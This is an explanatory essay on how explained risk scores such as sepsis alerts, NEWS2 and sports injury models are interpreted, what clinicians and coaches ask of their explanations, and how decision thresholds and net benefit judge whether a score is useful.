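# What practitioners need from explained risk scores in clinical and sports medicine

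## What a risk score and its explanation say

A risk score is a model's estimate of the probability that a specific event, such as a heart attack or a torn muscle, will happen to a person within a stated time. The model is a formula or program that its developers fitted to the records of earlier patients or athletes. Two scores in everyday use, QRISK and PREVENT, estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Doctors and patients consult them when deciding whether to start preventive medication (Yan, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*).

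Many newer risk scores update every day or every minute and come with an explanation, usually a short list of the factors that raised or lowered the person's score. The practitioner (the doctor, nurse, physiotherapist, sports scientist or coach who has to act on the score) sees the score and explanation together. Software that gives practitioners patient-specific information or advice when they make a decision is called clinical decision support.

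### Who acts on the scores

Hospitals use risk scores to identify patients who are getting worse before they reach a crisis. These scores often target sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the American company Epic Systems, calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each emergency or admitted patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals were running the second version in August 2025.

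Ward nurses and doctors respond to alerts of this kind, as do rapid response teams. *Assessing Clinical Impressions of Early Warning Score Integration* describes these teams as groups, often of nurses, respiratory therapists and physicians, who bring critical-care skills to unstable patients outside intensive care. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who worked with another sepsis system, TREWS, at a 285-bed American hospital. The staff described it as a second pair of eyes and let its alerts influence whom they saw next, but considered diagnosis and treatment their own responsibility. When they disagreed with an alert, they followed their own judgment. That hospital may have accepted its system more readily than most would.

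In team sport, the event is an injury, the horizon is the next session or week, and the person who acts on the score is a physiotherapist, sports scientist or coach. Most of the inputs describe training load, the amount of physical work an athlete does. *Injury Prediction and Risk Modelling in Team Sports Using Artificial Intelligence* (Tsenos, Kokkotis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies, separates external load from internal load. External load is the work itself, such as distance, sprints and accelerations, which GPS units and motion sensors record. Internal load is the body's response to that work, measured by heart rate and ratings of effort or tiredness, and it can differ considerably between two players who run the same distance.

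A doctor who gets a sepsis alert can examine the patient. The TREWS developers held alerts back until signs of organ dysfunction had appeared, which gave staff something to verify. A physiotherapist who sees a high injury score for a player who feels fine has much less to examine, so the list of factors matters more.

Five concepts help practitioners judge whether a risk score deserves attention at all. Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who will have the event above those who will not. Researchers usually report it as the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Epic model's AUC ran from 0.82 to 0.92 across four American health systems. In *Machine Learning Model Development and Evaluation for Non-contact Lower Limb Injury Risk*, Leckey, van Dyk and colleagues (2026) built five injury models for Irish professional rugby, and the best reached 0.66. Calibration is agreement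 between predicted and observed risk, so about 10% of the people who get a score of 10% should have the event. External validation means testing a model on people from a different place, team or period than those used to develop it. The decision threshold is the level of risk above which a practitioner expects acting to do more good than harm. Net benefit measures a model's usefulness by subtracting false alarms, weighted by the harm they do, from correct alarms.

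### Forms of explanation

Some models are small enough to read, so they serve as their own explanation. One is NEWS2, the current version of the National Early Warning Score, which NHS England has endorsed for adult patients. Staff give points for six measurements and add two points if the patient needs extra oxygen. For example, a patient might be alert with normal blood pressure, breathe 22 times a minute, and have an oxygen saturation of 95% on room air, a pulse of 105 and a temperature of 38.4°C. The Royal College of Physicians' chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), gives this patient 2 points for breathing rate and 1 each for oxygen saturation, pulse and temperature, for a total of 5.

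The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) specifies a response for each total. A competent nurse assesses a patient who scores 1 to 4. A patient who scores 5 or 6 needs an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor or an acute team nurse, and a patient who scores 7 or more needs an emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills. So this patient needs an urgent review, and anyone holding the chart can see that breathing contributed most to the score. The total is a number of points, not a probability, so NEWS2 is a risk score only in a looser sense.

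A readable model can be less accurate than an opaque one, though the difference is not always large. Yan and colleagues predicted falls and related injuries in a Scottish dataset of 245,614 patients, first with a Cox model, a standard statistical formula whose terms a specialist can inspect one by one. Its C-index, a measure similar to the AUC for events that unfold over time, was 0.805, compared with 0.820 for an opaque model that combined many decision trees. The team then added patterns from the opaque model to the Cox formula, which closed two thirds of the gap but left the formula with 221 interaction terms. The new formula is too long to calculate by hand at a bedside, though a statistician can audit it.

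When a model is too large to understand by reading it, the usual alternative is feature attribution, which divides a single prediction among the inputs and gives each a positive or negative share. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) does this with a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The SHAP values add up to the difference between this prediction and a baseline prediction. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) found that SHAP was the most common explainability method in its field, although only 29.5% of the studies it covered reported using any such method. Explanations are rarer in sport. *Biomechanical and movement-quality predictors of lower-limb load-related injury in collegiate athletes* cites a review in which about 18% of injury-prediction studies offered some form of explanation and 13% used Shapley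 values.

In a hypothetical example, a football club's model gives a player a 12% chance of a muscle injury in the next seven days. The baseline, the model's prediction before it uses any information about that player, is 4%.

SHAP values for a model like this are usually in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 4% gives odds of 4/96, or about 0.042. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is −3.18 in this case. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds.

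| Factor | SHAP value (log-odds) | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Hamstring injury last season | +0.60 | 1.82 |
| More high-speed running than usual | +0.40 | 1.49 |
| Poor sleep | +0.25 | 1.28 |
| Age | +0.10 | 1.11 |
| Good self-rated readiness | −0.16 | 0.85 |
| Sum | +1.19 | 3.29 |

Adding 1.19 to the baseline of −3.18 gives −1.99, which converts back to 12%. Log-odds are an awkward unit, but percentage points would be worse, because the same SHAP value changes the risk by a different number of points depending on the starting risk. The +0.40 for running raises the risk from 4% to 5.8% when added to the baseline alone, but from 8.4% to 12% when added after the other four factors.

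Real models produce lists much like this one. In *Time-to-Injury Forecasting in Elite Female Football*, Catterall, Midoglu and Lynch (2026) trained a neural network to forecast injury over the following seven days, using two seasons of records from 37 elite players in Norway, who had 43 injuries between them. They computed SHAP values for one player on one high-risk day. Stress, high-intensity running, low mood and fatigue raised the predicted risk, while readiness and longer sleep lowered it a little. The player then had an acute thigh injury. The case is encouraging, but the researchers chose the player for whom the model had performed best.

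A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the model's output. With the usual amount of high-speed running, the invented footballer's score would have been about 8% (assuming the model adds its inputs up, so that normal running removes exactly 0.40). Without last season's hamstring injury, it would have been 7%. The second drop is larger, but knowing about it doesn't help anyone plan a training week. Developers can rule out such statements in advance with constraints on the inputs. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) distinguishes limits on the values an input may take from limits on whether it may change at all.

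### Faithful, persuasive, actionable

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) describe a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. An unfaithful explanation could lead the clinician to rely on the model for the wrong reasons. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is about language models, but it states a simple test in general terms: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. For example, someone who has seen the footballer's list should be better at guessing the score of a teammate with the same history and normal sleep. Shanklin and colleagues prove that some more formal measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations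 in opposite orders.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the word plausibility for how convincing an explanation is to people, and point out that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The footballer's list looks like one an experienced physiotherapist might have written, but it would be just as convincing if the software had made it up. A faithful explanation can also seem implausible. One of the key predictors in Catterall and colleagues' data was the share of wellness questionnaires a player had left unanswered, which few coaches would have listed as an injury risk.

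Some researchers would put less weight on both properties. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper about language models' explanations of themselves, argues that such explanations get their value from helping people make decisions, even if they don't literally describe the model's reasoning. That may be defensible for a chatbot, but it applies poorly to a risk score. A coach reads the list of factors to find out why the score is 12%, and if the list sounds helpful but misdescribes the model, the coach acts on the wrong factor.

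Persuasive explanations tend to matter because they affect practitioners' trust in the model. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which is whether people act on the advice. A coach can trust the software without ever changing a session because of it, or follow its advice despite misgivings. Clubs and hospitals should want appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough checking, leads to over-reliance.

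To see which of these has happened, one needs to know what the practitioner thought beforehand. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the combinations. Suppose a doctor has decided that a patient does not have sepsis, and then an alert arrives. If the patient does have sepsis, changing course is correct reliance and holding firm is under-reliance. If the alert is false, changing course is over-reliance and holding firm is correct. If the doctor already suspected sepsis, nobody can tell from the decision whether the alert influenced it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes from earlier research that people may also scrutinise the reasoning less when they already share the conclusion.

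This scheme suits a diagnosis better than a forecast. A score of 12% is neither right nor wrong about one player in one week. If the model is well calibrated, about 88 of every 100 players with that score will not injure a muscle that week, so a coach who rested all 100 would have rested about 88 who did not need it. Whether that is over-reliance depends on the decision threshold, which in turn depends on how harmful a missed session is compared with a torn muscle.

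An explanation is actionable if it helps a practitioner choose an action that improves the outcome, not merely the score. This definition is stricter than the usual technical one, which counts a counterfactual as actionable if it respects the limits on which inputs can change. For example, the footballer could give an even better readiness rating tomorrow, which would lower the risk score without changing the state of the hamstring.

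Only some of the footballer's factors are modifiable (able to be changed). Age and last season's injury are fixed, and together they account for 0.70 of the 1.35 by which the listed factors raise the risk. Sleep can be changed, though more by the player than by the coach. The rugby model of Leckey and colleagues offered even less that could be changed, since they class four of its five most influential factors as non-modifiable, including whether the next day held a match or a training session. (A coach who cannot move a match can still leave a player out of it, so the label depends partly on who is deciding.) The fifth factor was a 28-day average of each player's top speed, with higher speeds going with lower predicted risk.

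High-speed running is the only factor on the footballer's list that the coach controls directly. Catterall and colleagues expect coaches to use lists like this to adjust training. A return to normal running would lower the player's score from 12% to about 8%, but the +0.40 is only running's contribution to the prediction. The coach needs the causal effect, which is how much deliberately cutting the running would change the injury risk, and Leckey and colleagues warn against reading SHAP values that way. The coach still has to decide whether the player should sprint less this week.

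## What practitioners ask for before they act

Most of the evidence on what practitioners want from an explained risk score comes from interview studies of 10 to 15 people each. Nearly all of them worked in hospitals, and they were judging tools they had never used on a patient. Sport has larger surveys, but these cover data and injury prediction in general, with little on explanations.

### Alarms that contradict the doctor

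*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) is an early interview study that later researchers still draw on. The researchers interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Half were still in specialist training. All were chosen because they already knew about machine-learning tools, so they probably knew more about them than most of their colleagues did.

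The interviewers asked each clinician to imagine an alarm that contradicted their own impression. In the intensive care version, a model that follows vital signs warns that a patient is about to have a cardiac arrest the clinician had not suspected. In the emergency version, a patient looks generally well but the model puts them in a high-risk category. The interviewers asked how the clinician would check the alarm, what they currently do when an alert surprises them, and what they would want to know about the system.

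The clinicians wanted to see which measurements had triggered the alarm so they could compare them with their own reasoning. They also have to justify decisions to patients and colleagues, and expected to use the explanation for that. They did not expect the model to be right every time, and would accept a weaker model if they knew why it was weak, for example because it lacked part of the patient's history.

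Tonekaboni and colleagues sorted the requests into five classes of explanation:

- the inputs that drove this patient's score, and those that matter across patients in general
- similar patients from the model's data
- the model's certainty about its prediction
- the changes in the patient's condition that led to the prediction
- a model simple enough to follow, with reasoning close to that of ordinary evidence-based medicine

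Clinicians had mixed views on being shown similar patients. They thought it could help with a difficult diagnosis, but not in intensive care or the emergency department, where time is short. They also pointed out that two patients can reach the same outcome in very different ways, so the value of the comparison depends heavily on how the software defines similarity. Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that counterfactual explanations are also poorly suited to intensive care, because clinicians who must act at once have little time to read a list of alternative scenarios.

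Some clinicians wanted to know about similar patients for a different reason, which was to learn what staff had done for them and how it had turned out. Of all the requests in the interviews, this was the closest to a question about causal effects. However, past patients' outcomes are an unreliable guide to a treatment's effect, because doctors choose treatments partly according to how ill someone is.

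The researchers then proposed three tests for an explanation. The first, domain-appropriate representation, requires an explanation to suit the task and leave out whatever the user already knows or cannot use. Age may drive a score, for instance, but highlighting it is pointless if staff would do the same for a patient of any age. The second, potential actionability, requires an explanation to inform the next step, even if that is only checking on the patient or ordering another blood test. An explanation could pass this test without being actionable in the stricter sense, because the step it suggests might not help the patient.

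The remaining test is consistency. Different predictions should come with visibly different explanations, and an explanation should change only when something clinically relevant has changed, not because the developers redesigned the model. If the footballer's score fell from 12% to 8% overnight, the coach should be able to see why from the list. This test comes less from the interviews than from earlier technical work, which had found common explanation methods inconsistent outside medicine.

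### Bar charts, rules and what-if tables

Later researchers showed people actual examples. In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2025) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, in fields including general practice, cancer care, radiology and surgery. The half-hour interviews covered a toy example with three explanations: a bar chart of SHAP values, a counterfactual and a short set of weighted rules.

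In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) chose a more realistic setting. Their prototype is meant to warn cardiologists when a heart failure patient living at home is about to get suddenly worse. Twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist looked at one real patient's blood results, along with a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals, and a rule stating that two of the blood values were enough to put the patient in the high-risk band.

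SHAP ranked highest in both countries. Twelve of the 15 Germans ranked it first, and many liked being able to understand it at a glance. Ten ranked the rule last, often because they learned nothing new from it. But SHAP appeared as coloured bars, the counterfactuals as a table of figures and the rule as text, so the participants may have preferred the bar chart rather than the explanation it showed. Two of the Dutch clinicians admitted they already knew the format and might favour it for that reason.

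Some people were also suspicious of the bars because they were so simple. One Dutch clinician found them almost "not believable" for a decision with many factors, and another asked, "is it really then that simple?" The clinicians found rules easier to believe because they could follow the mechanism, though two of the ten who discussed rules thought a long set would be too complicated to use on the spot.

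Practitioners' opinions of counterfactuals seem to depend on how much time they have. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) describes a pilot in which 10 cardiologists and internists rated counterfactuals 4.2 out of 5, just below a SHAP summary chart at 4.5. One comment praised them as guidance for counselling patients. A typical counterfactual was that reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%. Such a statement suits an unhurried conversation about prevention much better than a cardiac arrest alarm. It also sounds like a promise about treatment, but the model can only support a claim about how its own score would change.

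Some of the German participants saw this danger. The model relied heavily on NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain, and the internist objected that doctors cannot influence it directly. A cardiologist worried that a counterfactual with higher haemoglobin might wrongly prompt someone to give a transfusion. Six of the 15 participants at first misread the three alternatives as one patient at three points in time.

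The bar chart invited the same kind of inference, with less objection. One cardiologist said they would factor it into medication dosing.

Eight of the Germans wanted more than one form of explanation, typically the bar chart by default with the counterfactuals available on a click. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 clinicians in Bangladesh who judged explanations of maternal health risk also preferred a combined explanation, choosing it over single methods in 30 of 42 responses. All 14 clinicians had less than five years' experience, and experience may well affect how much explanation a person wants.

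### Normal ranges, trends and certainty

A feature attribution does not show whether a value is normal or whether it is rising or falling. A heart failure nurse told Haas and colleagues that adding normal ranges would make the chart complete. A cardiologist added that a steep rise can matter more than any single value. Another said that a risk score of 83% meant little to them, but a tenfold increase would make them call the patient immediately. In the footballer's case, a risk of 12% after several weeks at 4% would deserve more attention than 12% all season.

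Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, heard much the same from seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. They looked at a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient will trigger the hospital's early warning score. Ten of the 14 wanted trends in vital signs and other useful data, not isolated routine facts. One nurse said everyone already knows that a long stay raises the risk of complications, so listing it adds little.

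Nine of the 14 also wanted the patient's history and other illnesses alongside the score, while seven wanted explanations to be short and optional. Developers can't satisfy both groups on one screen, which is a good argument for showing the detail only when the user clicks for it.

Six of the Australians asked how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. Clinicians in Toronto had suggested that a system should give an alert only when its prediction was very certain, because they feared alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alerts after too many false ones. Röber and colleagues report that their interviewees would trust a model more if it gave certainty scores. About half of them also asked, unprompted, about the data behind the model, the sample size or how the developers had validated it.

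A score of 12% already expresses uncertainty about the player, but the coach also needs to know how far off the 12% itself might be. Tonekaboni and colleagues distinguish two sources of this error. The model's parameters may be uncertain, for example because it learned from few players like this one. The data may also be noisy or incomplete, for example because the player skipped three questionnaires, which the club can follow up by tomorrow.

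### Being right matters more than explaining well

Two attribution methods can produce different factors for the same prediction. Rahman and colleagues tested how much this bothers people by showing participants two patients, each with a correct alert and a list of three factors from each method. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that triggered the alert at the top, and the second left it out. For the other patient, both lists included the triggering vital sign but ranked it differently.

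The participants were not very concerned. They would assess the patient anyway, and three said that different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was poor, and then work out what was wrong with the patient.

This attitude makes sense on a ward, where an examination can settle the matter. It would be less sensible in a football club, where one method might attribute the risk to running and the other to sleep, and the two lists would suggest different actions. The Australian exercise was also easier than real life because every alert in it was correct.

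Eleven of the 14 said that trust grows through repeated use and good results. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most at the beginning, and more to junior staff than to senior staff, who come to rely on the tool's record and their own judgment. The Toronto clinicians also said they would keep using a tool if it proved right about their own patients. A sports club has far fewer chances to check whether a tool is right. With a few dozen injuries in two seasons, as in Catterall and colleagues' data, a coach would need years to judge a tool by experience alone.

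Explanations are also only a small part of what affects trust. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies from 2020 to 2024, 16 of them qualitative, and found eight themes. Transparency was one, and the others were training, ease of use, clinical reliability, validation in different settings, ethics and liability, patient-centred design, and the freedom to adapt or overrule the tool. The reviewers rated most of the qualitative work as valuable, but the studies differed too much in design to rank the themes.

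Some clinicians would not need to understand the model. Three of the eight interviewed by Röber and colleagues said they would trust it if it were tested and certified, as laboratory equipment is. Another interviewee separated trust from responsibility, and wondered how a doctor could feel comfortable answering for a decision "when it's not your own thought". For this interviewee, a doctor needs both a reliable score and reasons they can adopt as their own.

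### How sport differs

People in elite sport like the idea of injury prediction. In *Perceptions and beliefs on sports injury prediction*, Dandrieux, Navarro and colleagues (2024) surveyed athletes, coaches and health professionals at the 2022 European Athletics Championships. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents' interest in injury prediction, intention to use it and expected help from it all averaged 84 or 85. Only 54 of about 2,410 eligible people replied, and those with no interest in the subject had little reason to. Respondents also rated the idea of prediction without having to weigh it against false alarms or missed sessions.

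Respondents expected prediction to cause moderate stress, 41 on average, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 100. Some athletes would presumably worry about a high risk score and others would not, so a club has to think about how it tells them.

Football clubs collect a lot of data but use prediction less than simpler methods. *Data analytics practices and reporting strategies in senior football* (Dello Iacono, Datson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 206 practitioners from all six of FIFA's confederations. Nearly three quarters worked in performance departments and only 9% in medical ones. About 90% used exploratory analysis, meaning summaries and charts of the data. Modelling, forecasting and prediction were the least common approach. The paper reports that 54% used them, but its count of respondents works out to 68%. Reports most often contained summary tables, which 92% of respondents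 used.

The survey also found that reports usually go out daily or weekly. More than three quarters of respondents in the top two tiers and in national teams regularly used live data to change a training session in progress. An injury score that arrives after training comes too late for most of these decisions.

Performance and medical staff most often looked first to other professionals and the industry for new metrics, while data staff preferred in-house projects. Scientific literature was the least popular source in every department. An injury score could therefore spread between clubs on reputation before anyone had tested it properly.

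#### The coach often decides

A doctor who receives an alert can usually act on it, but a physiotherapist or sports scientist often has to persuade a coach, who designs the session and picks the team. In some clubs, the medical staff's advice reaches the head coach through the fitness coach, so the explanation also has to stay accurate when the fitness coach repeats it.

Nosek, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *You can't play in the Premier League without good sprint distance*, interviewed five academy coaches at one Premier League club about training load data. They showed the coaches a composite score from principal component analysis, a method that condenses many overlapping measurements into a few combined ones. One coach was happy to have just the score and learn over time what a good one looked like. Another liked the layout but found the calculation too hard to understand.

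The coaches favoured total distance, high-speed running and sprint distance, and had little use for accelerations and decelerations. They wanted to know whether a player had done more or less than usual, mainly to plan later sessions and to check their own impressions. Earlier work at the club had found that too much information put coaches off. These findings come from only five coaches at one club, and the interviewer worked there as a sports scientist, which could have made the coaches franker or more polite.

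Clearer explanations and better software are unlikely to help a physiotherapist whom the coach ignores. Noesgaard and Sæther note that the literature favours shared decisions among coaches, medical staff and players. They add that authority can count for more than teamwork when each profession is confident in its own judgment and doesn't trust the others. *Good communication and good team building*, which draws on interviews with 10 team doctors from nine leading European clubs, links communication to the coach's leadership style and to how well the medical team is integrated into the club.

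#### The athlete supplies the data

Hospital scores rely mostly on measurements that staff or machines take. Many injury models also depend on athletes' own reports of sleep, mood, soreness and fatigue, and an athlete who fears being left out has a reason to report feeling well. In an earlier interview study of eight athletes, half admitted sometimes withholding the truth for fear of punishment. McCall, Wolfberg and colleagues (2023) cite that finding in *A Qualitative Study of 11 World‑Class Team‑Sport Athletes' Experiences Answering Subjective Questionnaires*, which investigates why athletes answer honestly or not.

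Their 11 interviewees, five women and six men, were generally curious at first and willing to be honest if the questions might make them better athletes. After that, their honesty depended largely on how staff made them feel, including whether staff seemed to care about them. In a separate survey that McCall and colleagues cite, 44% of respondents said that athletes did not receive enough feedback. Professional footballers in *What do athlete's really think* (2025) made similar requests, and the study recommends fewer monitoring tools, better feedback and a clear link between each tool and performance.

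Explaining a risk score can make the model's data less reliable. A footballer who learns that poor sleep raised the score, and who lost a starting place because of it, may report sleep less honestly next time. Athletes also have legal rights over such data, which affect what a club may collect and show.

#### Lost training is a cost

The simplest response to a hospital alert is to check on the patient, which takes a few minutes, whereas the obvious response to a high injury score is to cut training that players need to prepare for matches. The title of Nosek and colleagues' study quotes a coach saying that players need sprint distance to play at that level. The footballer's coach may have planned the high-speed running on the list for good reasons. Neither sports survey included a question about how many unnecessary rest days practitioners would accept to prevent one injury, so neither helps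 a club set its decision threshold.

### The stated requirements

The table below lists the requirements that follow from these findings and applies each to the footballer's score of 12%. "Both" means that at least one clinical study and one sports study support the requirement, although the sports evidence is more limited and sometimes shows what practitioners do rather than what they ask for. Coaches may also want the requirements marked "Clinical", but researchers have mostly not asked them.

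| Requirement | Evidence | Example for the footballer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the few factors that matter most, in familiar terms | Both | High-speed running, not a composite load index |
| Compare values with what is normal or usual, and show the trend | Both | This week's running beside the player's monthly average |
| Help with the next step | Both | A prompt to examine the hamstring before training |
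| Arrive before the decision and fit existing routines | Both | Part of the morning report |
| Let the user follow the method in outline | Both | One sentence on how history, load and questionnaires enter the score |
| Give evidence of accuracy in a similar setting | Clinical | Results from other clubs and from this club's past seasons |
| State the uncertainty and what the model did not know | Clinical | A note that three questionnaires are missing |
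| Keep further detail optional | Clinical | Counterfactuals behind a click |
| Leave room to overrule the score | Clinical | A way for staff to record why they disagreed |
| Tell athletes how staff use their answers, and give feedback | Sport | A short conversation about the sleep reports |

Practitioners want help with the next step, but they seldom ask for evidence that the step works. One exception was the Toronto clinicians' curiosity about what had happened to similar patients. Another was a concern in the Dutch interviews that changing an input changes the prediction but may not change the real outcome. Dello Iacono and colleagues argue that training interventions without proven causal benefits will not improve players' health or performance. They add that the controlled comparisons needed to prove such benefits are rarely feasible in football.

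### Whether the requests lead to better decisions

Practitioners are more likely to use a tool that meets these requirements, but they may not make better decisions with it. The people in these studies said what they liked or expected to like, usually after seeing one or two examples. Few had to make a decision with the tool, and none faced the consequences of that decision.

Practitioners also tended to like explanations that agreed with them. Twelve of the 14 Australians said they trust a tool more when it fits their thinking, and 10 of the 15 Germans said the SHAP chart matched their clinical experience. Agreement can be a reasonable check on a model, but it tests whether an explanation is plausible rather than faithful to the model. It is least useful when the practitioner is wrong, because an explanation that repeats the mistake will look especially convincing. Röber and colleagues warn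 that simple explanations may strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

Experiments give some grounds for this worry. Röber and colleagues cite two in which explanations did not help people identify incorrect predictions. Haas and colleagues describe another in which radiologists made more accurate diagnoses when the software highlighted the relevant parts of an image, but also overruled the software's mistakes less often.

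## Checking that the score is accurate enough for the decision

Explanations seem to do little to help people notice wrong predictions, so hospitals and clubs have to check a score's accuracy separately. How accurate it needs to be depends on what staff will do with it. A score might be accurate enough for choosing which players a physiotherapist examines before training, but not for deciding who misses a match.

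The check therefore starts with the decision. Before tomorrow's session, the footballer's coach has to decide, probably after talking to the physiotherapist, whether to keep the session as planned or cut the high-speed running. Cutting the running wastes some useful training if the player would have stayed fit anyway. If the coach changes nothing and the player tears a muscle, the club loses the player for weeks, although lighter training might not have prevented the injury.

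### The threshold for acting

Acting is worthwhile when, on average, it saves more days than it costs:

risk × relative reduction × days lost to injury > cost of acting

The relative reduction is the share of the risk that the action removes. Rearranging the terms gives the decision threshold:

threshold = cost of acting ÷ (relative reduction × days lost to injury)

Suppose a muscle injury keeps a player out for 20 days, and a lighter session means losing the equivalent of 0.3 days of training. If the lighter session reduces the risk by 20%, the threshold is 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 20), or 7.5%. If it reduces the risk by only 10%, the threshold is 15%.

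The footballer's 12% falls between the two. If cutting the running reduces the risk by 20%, it saves 0.48 days on average and loses 0.3, so the coach should cut it. If it reduces the risk by 10%, it saves only 0.24 days, and the coach should leave the session alone. The break-even point is a reduction of 12.5%. The size of the actual reduction has to come from evidence about what happens when clubs reduce running, because neither the score nor its list of factors includes it.

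The other inputs are partly matters of judgment. The loss from a light session may be more than 0.3 days in the week of a cup final, and doubling that loss doubles the threshold. Days are also a crude unit, since missing a final is worse than missing a friendly. A club can use money or league points instead, as long as it uses the same unit for both sides of the comparison.

Each action has its own threshold. Suppose an examination by the physiotherapist has a burden equivalent to 0.05 days and reduces the risk by 5%, because it occasionally finds an early strain. Its threshold is 5%, so the footballer should have the examination whichever assumption about running is right. Similarly, a sepsis score can justify a bedside visit at a much lower risk than it can justify antibiotics.

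### How many alarms are right

Now suppose the club has 25 players with an average weekly risk of 4%, so it expects one injury a week. The model gives an alarm for 60% of the players who then get injured (its sensitivity) and no alarm for 80% of those who stay fit (its specificity). An average week looks like this:

| | Injured | Not injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
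| No alarm | 0.4 | 19.2 | 19.6 |
| Total | 1 | 24 | 25 |

Only 0.6 of the 5.4 alarms, or about 11%, are right. Most are false because injuries are rare in any one week. This invented model is not unusually weak. *Biomechanical and movement-quality predictors of lower-limb load-related injury in collegiate athletes* followed 161 college athletes for a season, and its best model had a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 76%.

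Over that study's 30-week season, 23% of the athletes got injured. At that rate, the invented model's alarms would be right 47% of the time, with no change in its sensitivity or specificity. A club that wants weekly alarms therefore can't rely on the share of correct alarms in a season-long study. Such figures are also worth recalculating, because the college study reports that 46% of its alarms were right, but its sensitivity, specificity and injury count imply about 41%.

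Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is even more misleading. The invented model is right for 19.8 of the 25 players, or 79%. A model that never gave an alarm would be useless, yet it would be right for 24 of them, or 96%.

### Net benefit

*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which applies net benefit to screening for opioid misuse, gives the standard formula:

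net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of correct alarms (true positives), FP the number of false alarms (false positives), n the number of people and t the decision threshold.

The weight t/(1 − t) follows from the figures above. With a 20% reduction, acting on a player who would otherwise get injured saves 4 days on average and loses 0.3, a net gain of 3.7 days. Acting on a player who would have stayed fit loses 0.3 days. The ratio of loss to gain is 0.3/3.7, or 0.081, which equals t/(1 − t) when t is 0.075. The gain from one correct alarm therefore offsets the loss from about 12 false ones. With a 10% reduction, it offsets the loss from fewer than six.

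| | 20% reduction | 10% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 7.5% | 15% |
| Weight of a false alarm | 0.081 | 0.176 |
| Net benefit of acting on the alarms | 0.024 − 0.192 × 0.081 = +0.008 | 0.024 − 0.192 × 0.176 = −0.010 |
| Net benefit of acting on every player | −0.038 | −0.129 |
| Days gained or lost per week by acting on the alarms | +0.78 | −0.42 |

Acting on nobody has a net benefit of zero. So if lighter sessions reduce the risk by 20%, the club gains a little by following the alarms, and if they reduce it by 10%, the club would do better to switch the model off. A quicker way to reach the same answer is to compare the share of correct alarms with the threshold, since following the alarms beats doing nothing whenever the share is higher. Here the share is 11%, which is above the 7.5% threshold for a 20% reduction but below the 15% threshold for a 10% reduction.

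These calculations assume a fixed alarm level, as when the supplier sets it. A club that can choose its own level should match it to the threshold. At 15%, the club would get fewer alarms, and if the model is well calibrated, acting on them would on average do no worse than ignoring them.

A decision curve shows net benefit over a range of thresholds, which is useful when people disagree about how to weigh false alarms against missed cases. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests reading the vertical axis as "benefit" and the horizontal axis as "preference", and recommending a model if it has the highest benefit across the range of reasonable preferences. For this club, that range should include at least 7.5% to 15%, and the model with its fixed alarms fails before the threshold reaches 15%.

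*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends that every evaluation report the AUC, a smoothed calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the event. It advises against the F1 score, a common summary of correct and false alarms, partly because F1 does not count people correctly predicted not to have the event, who can be nearly the whole squad when 24 of 25 players stay fit each week.

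### Measuring usefulness as reduced uncertainty

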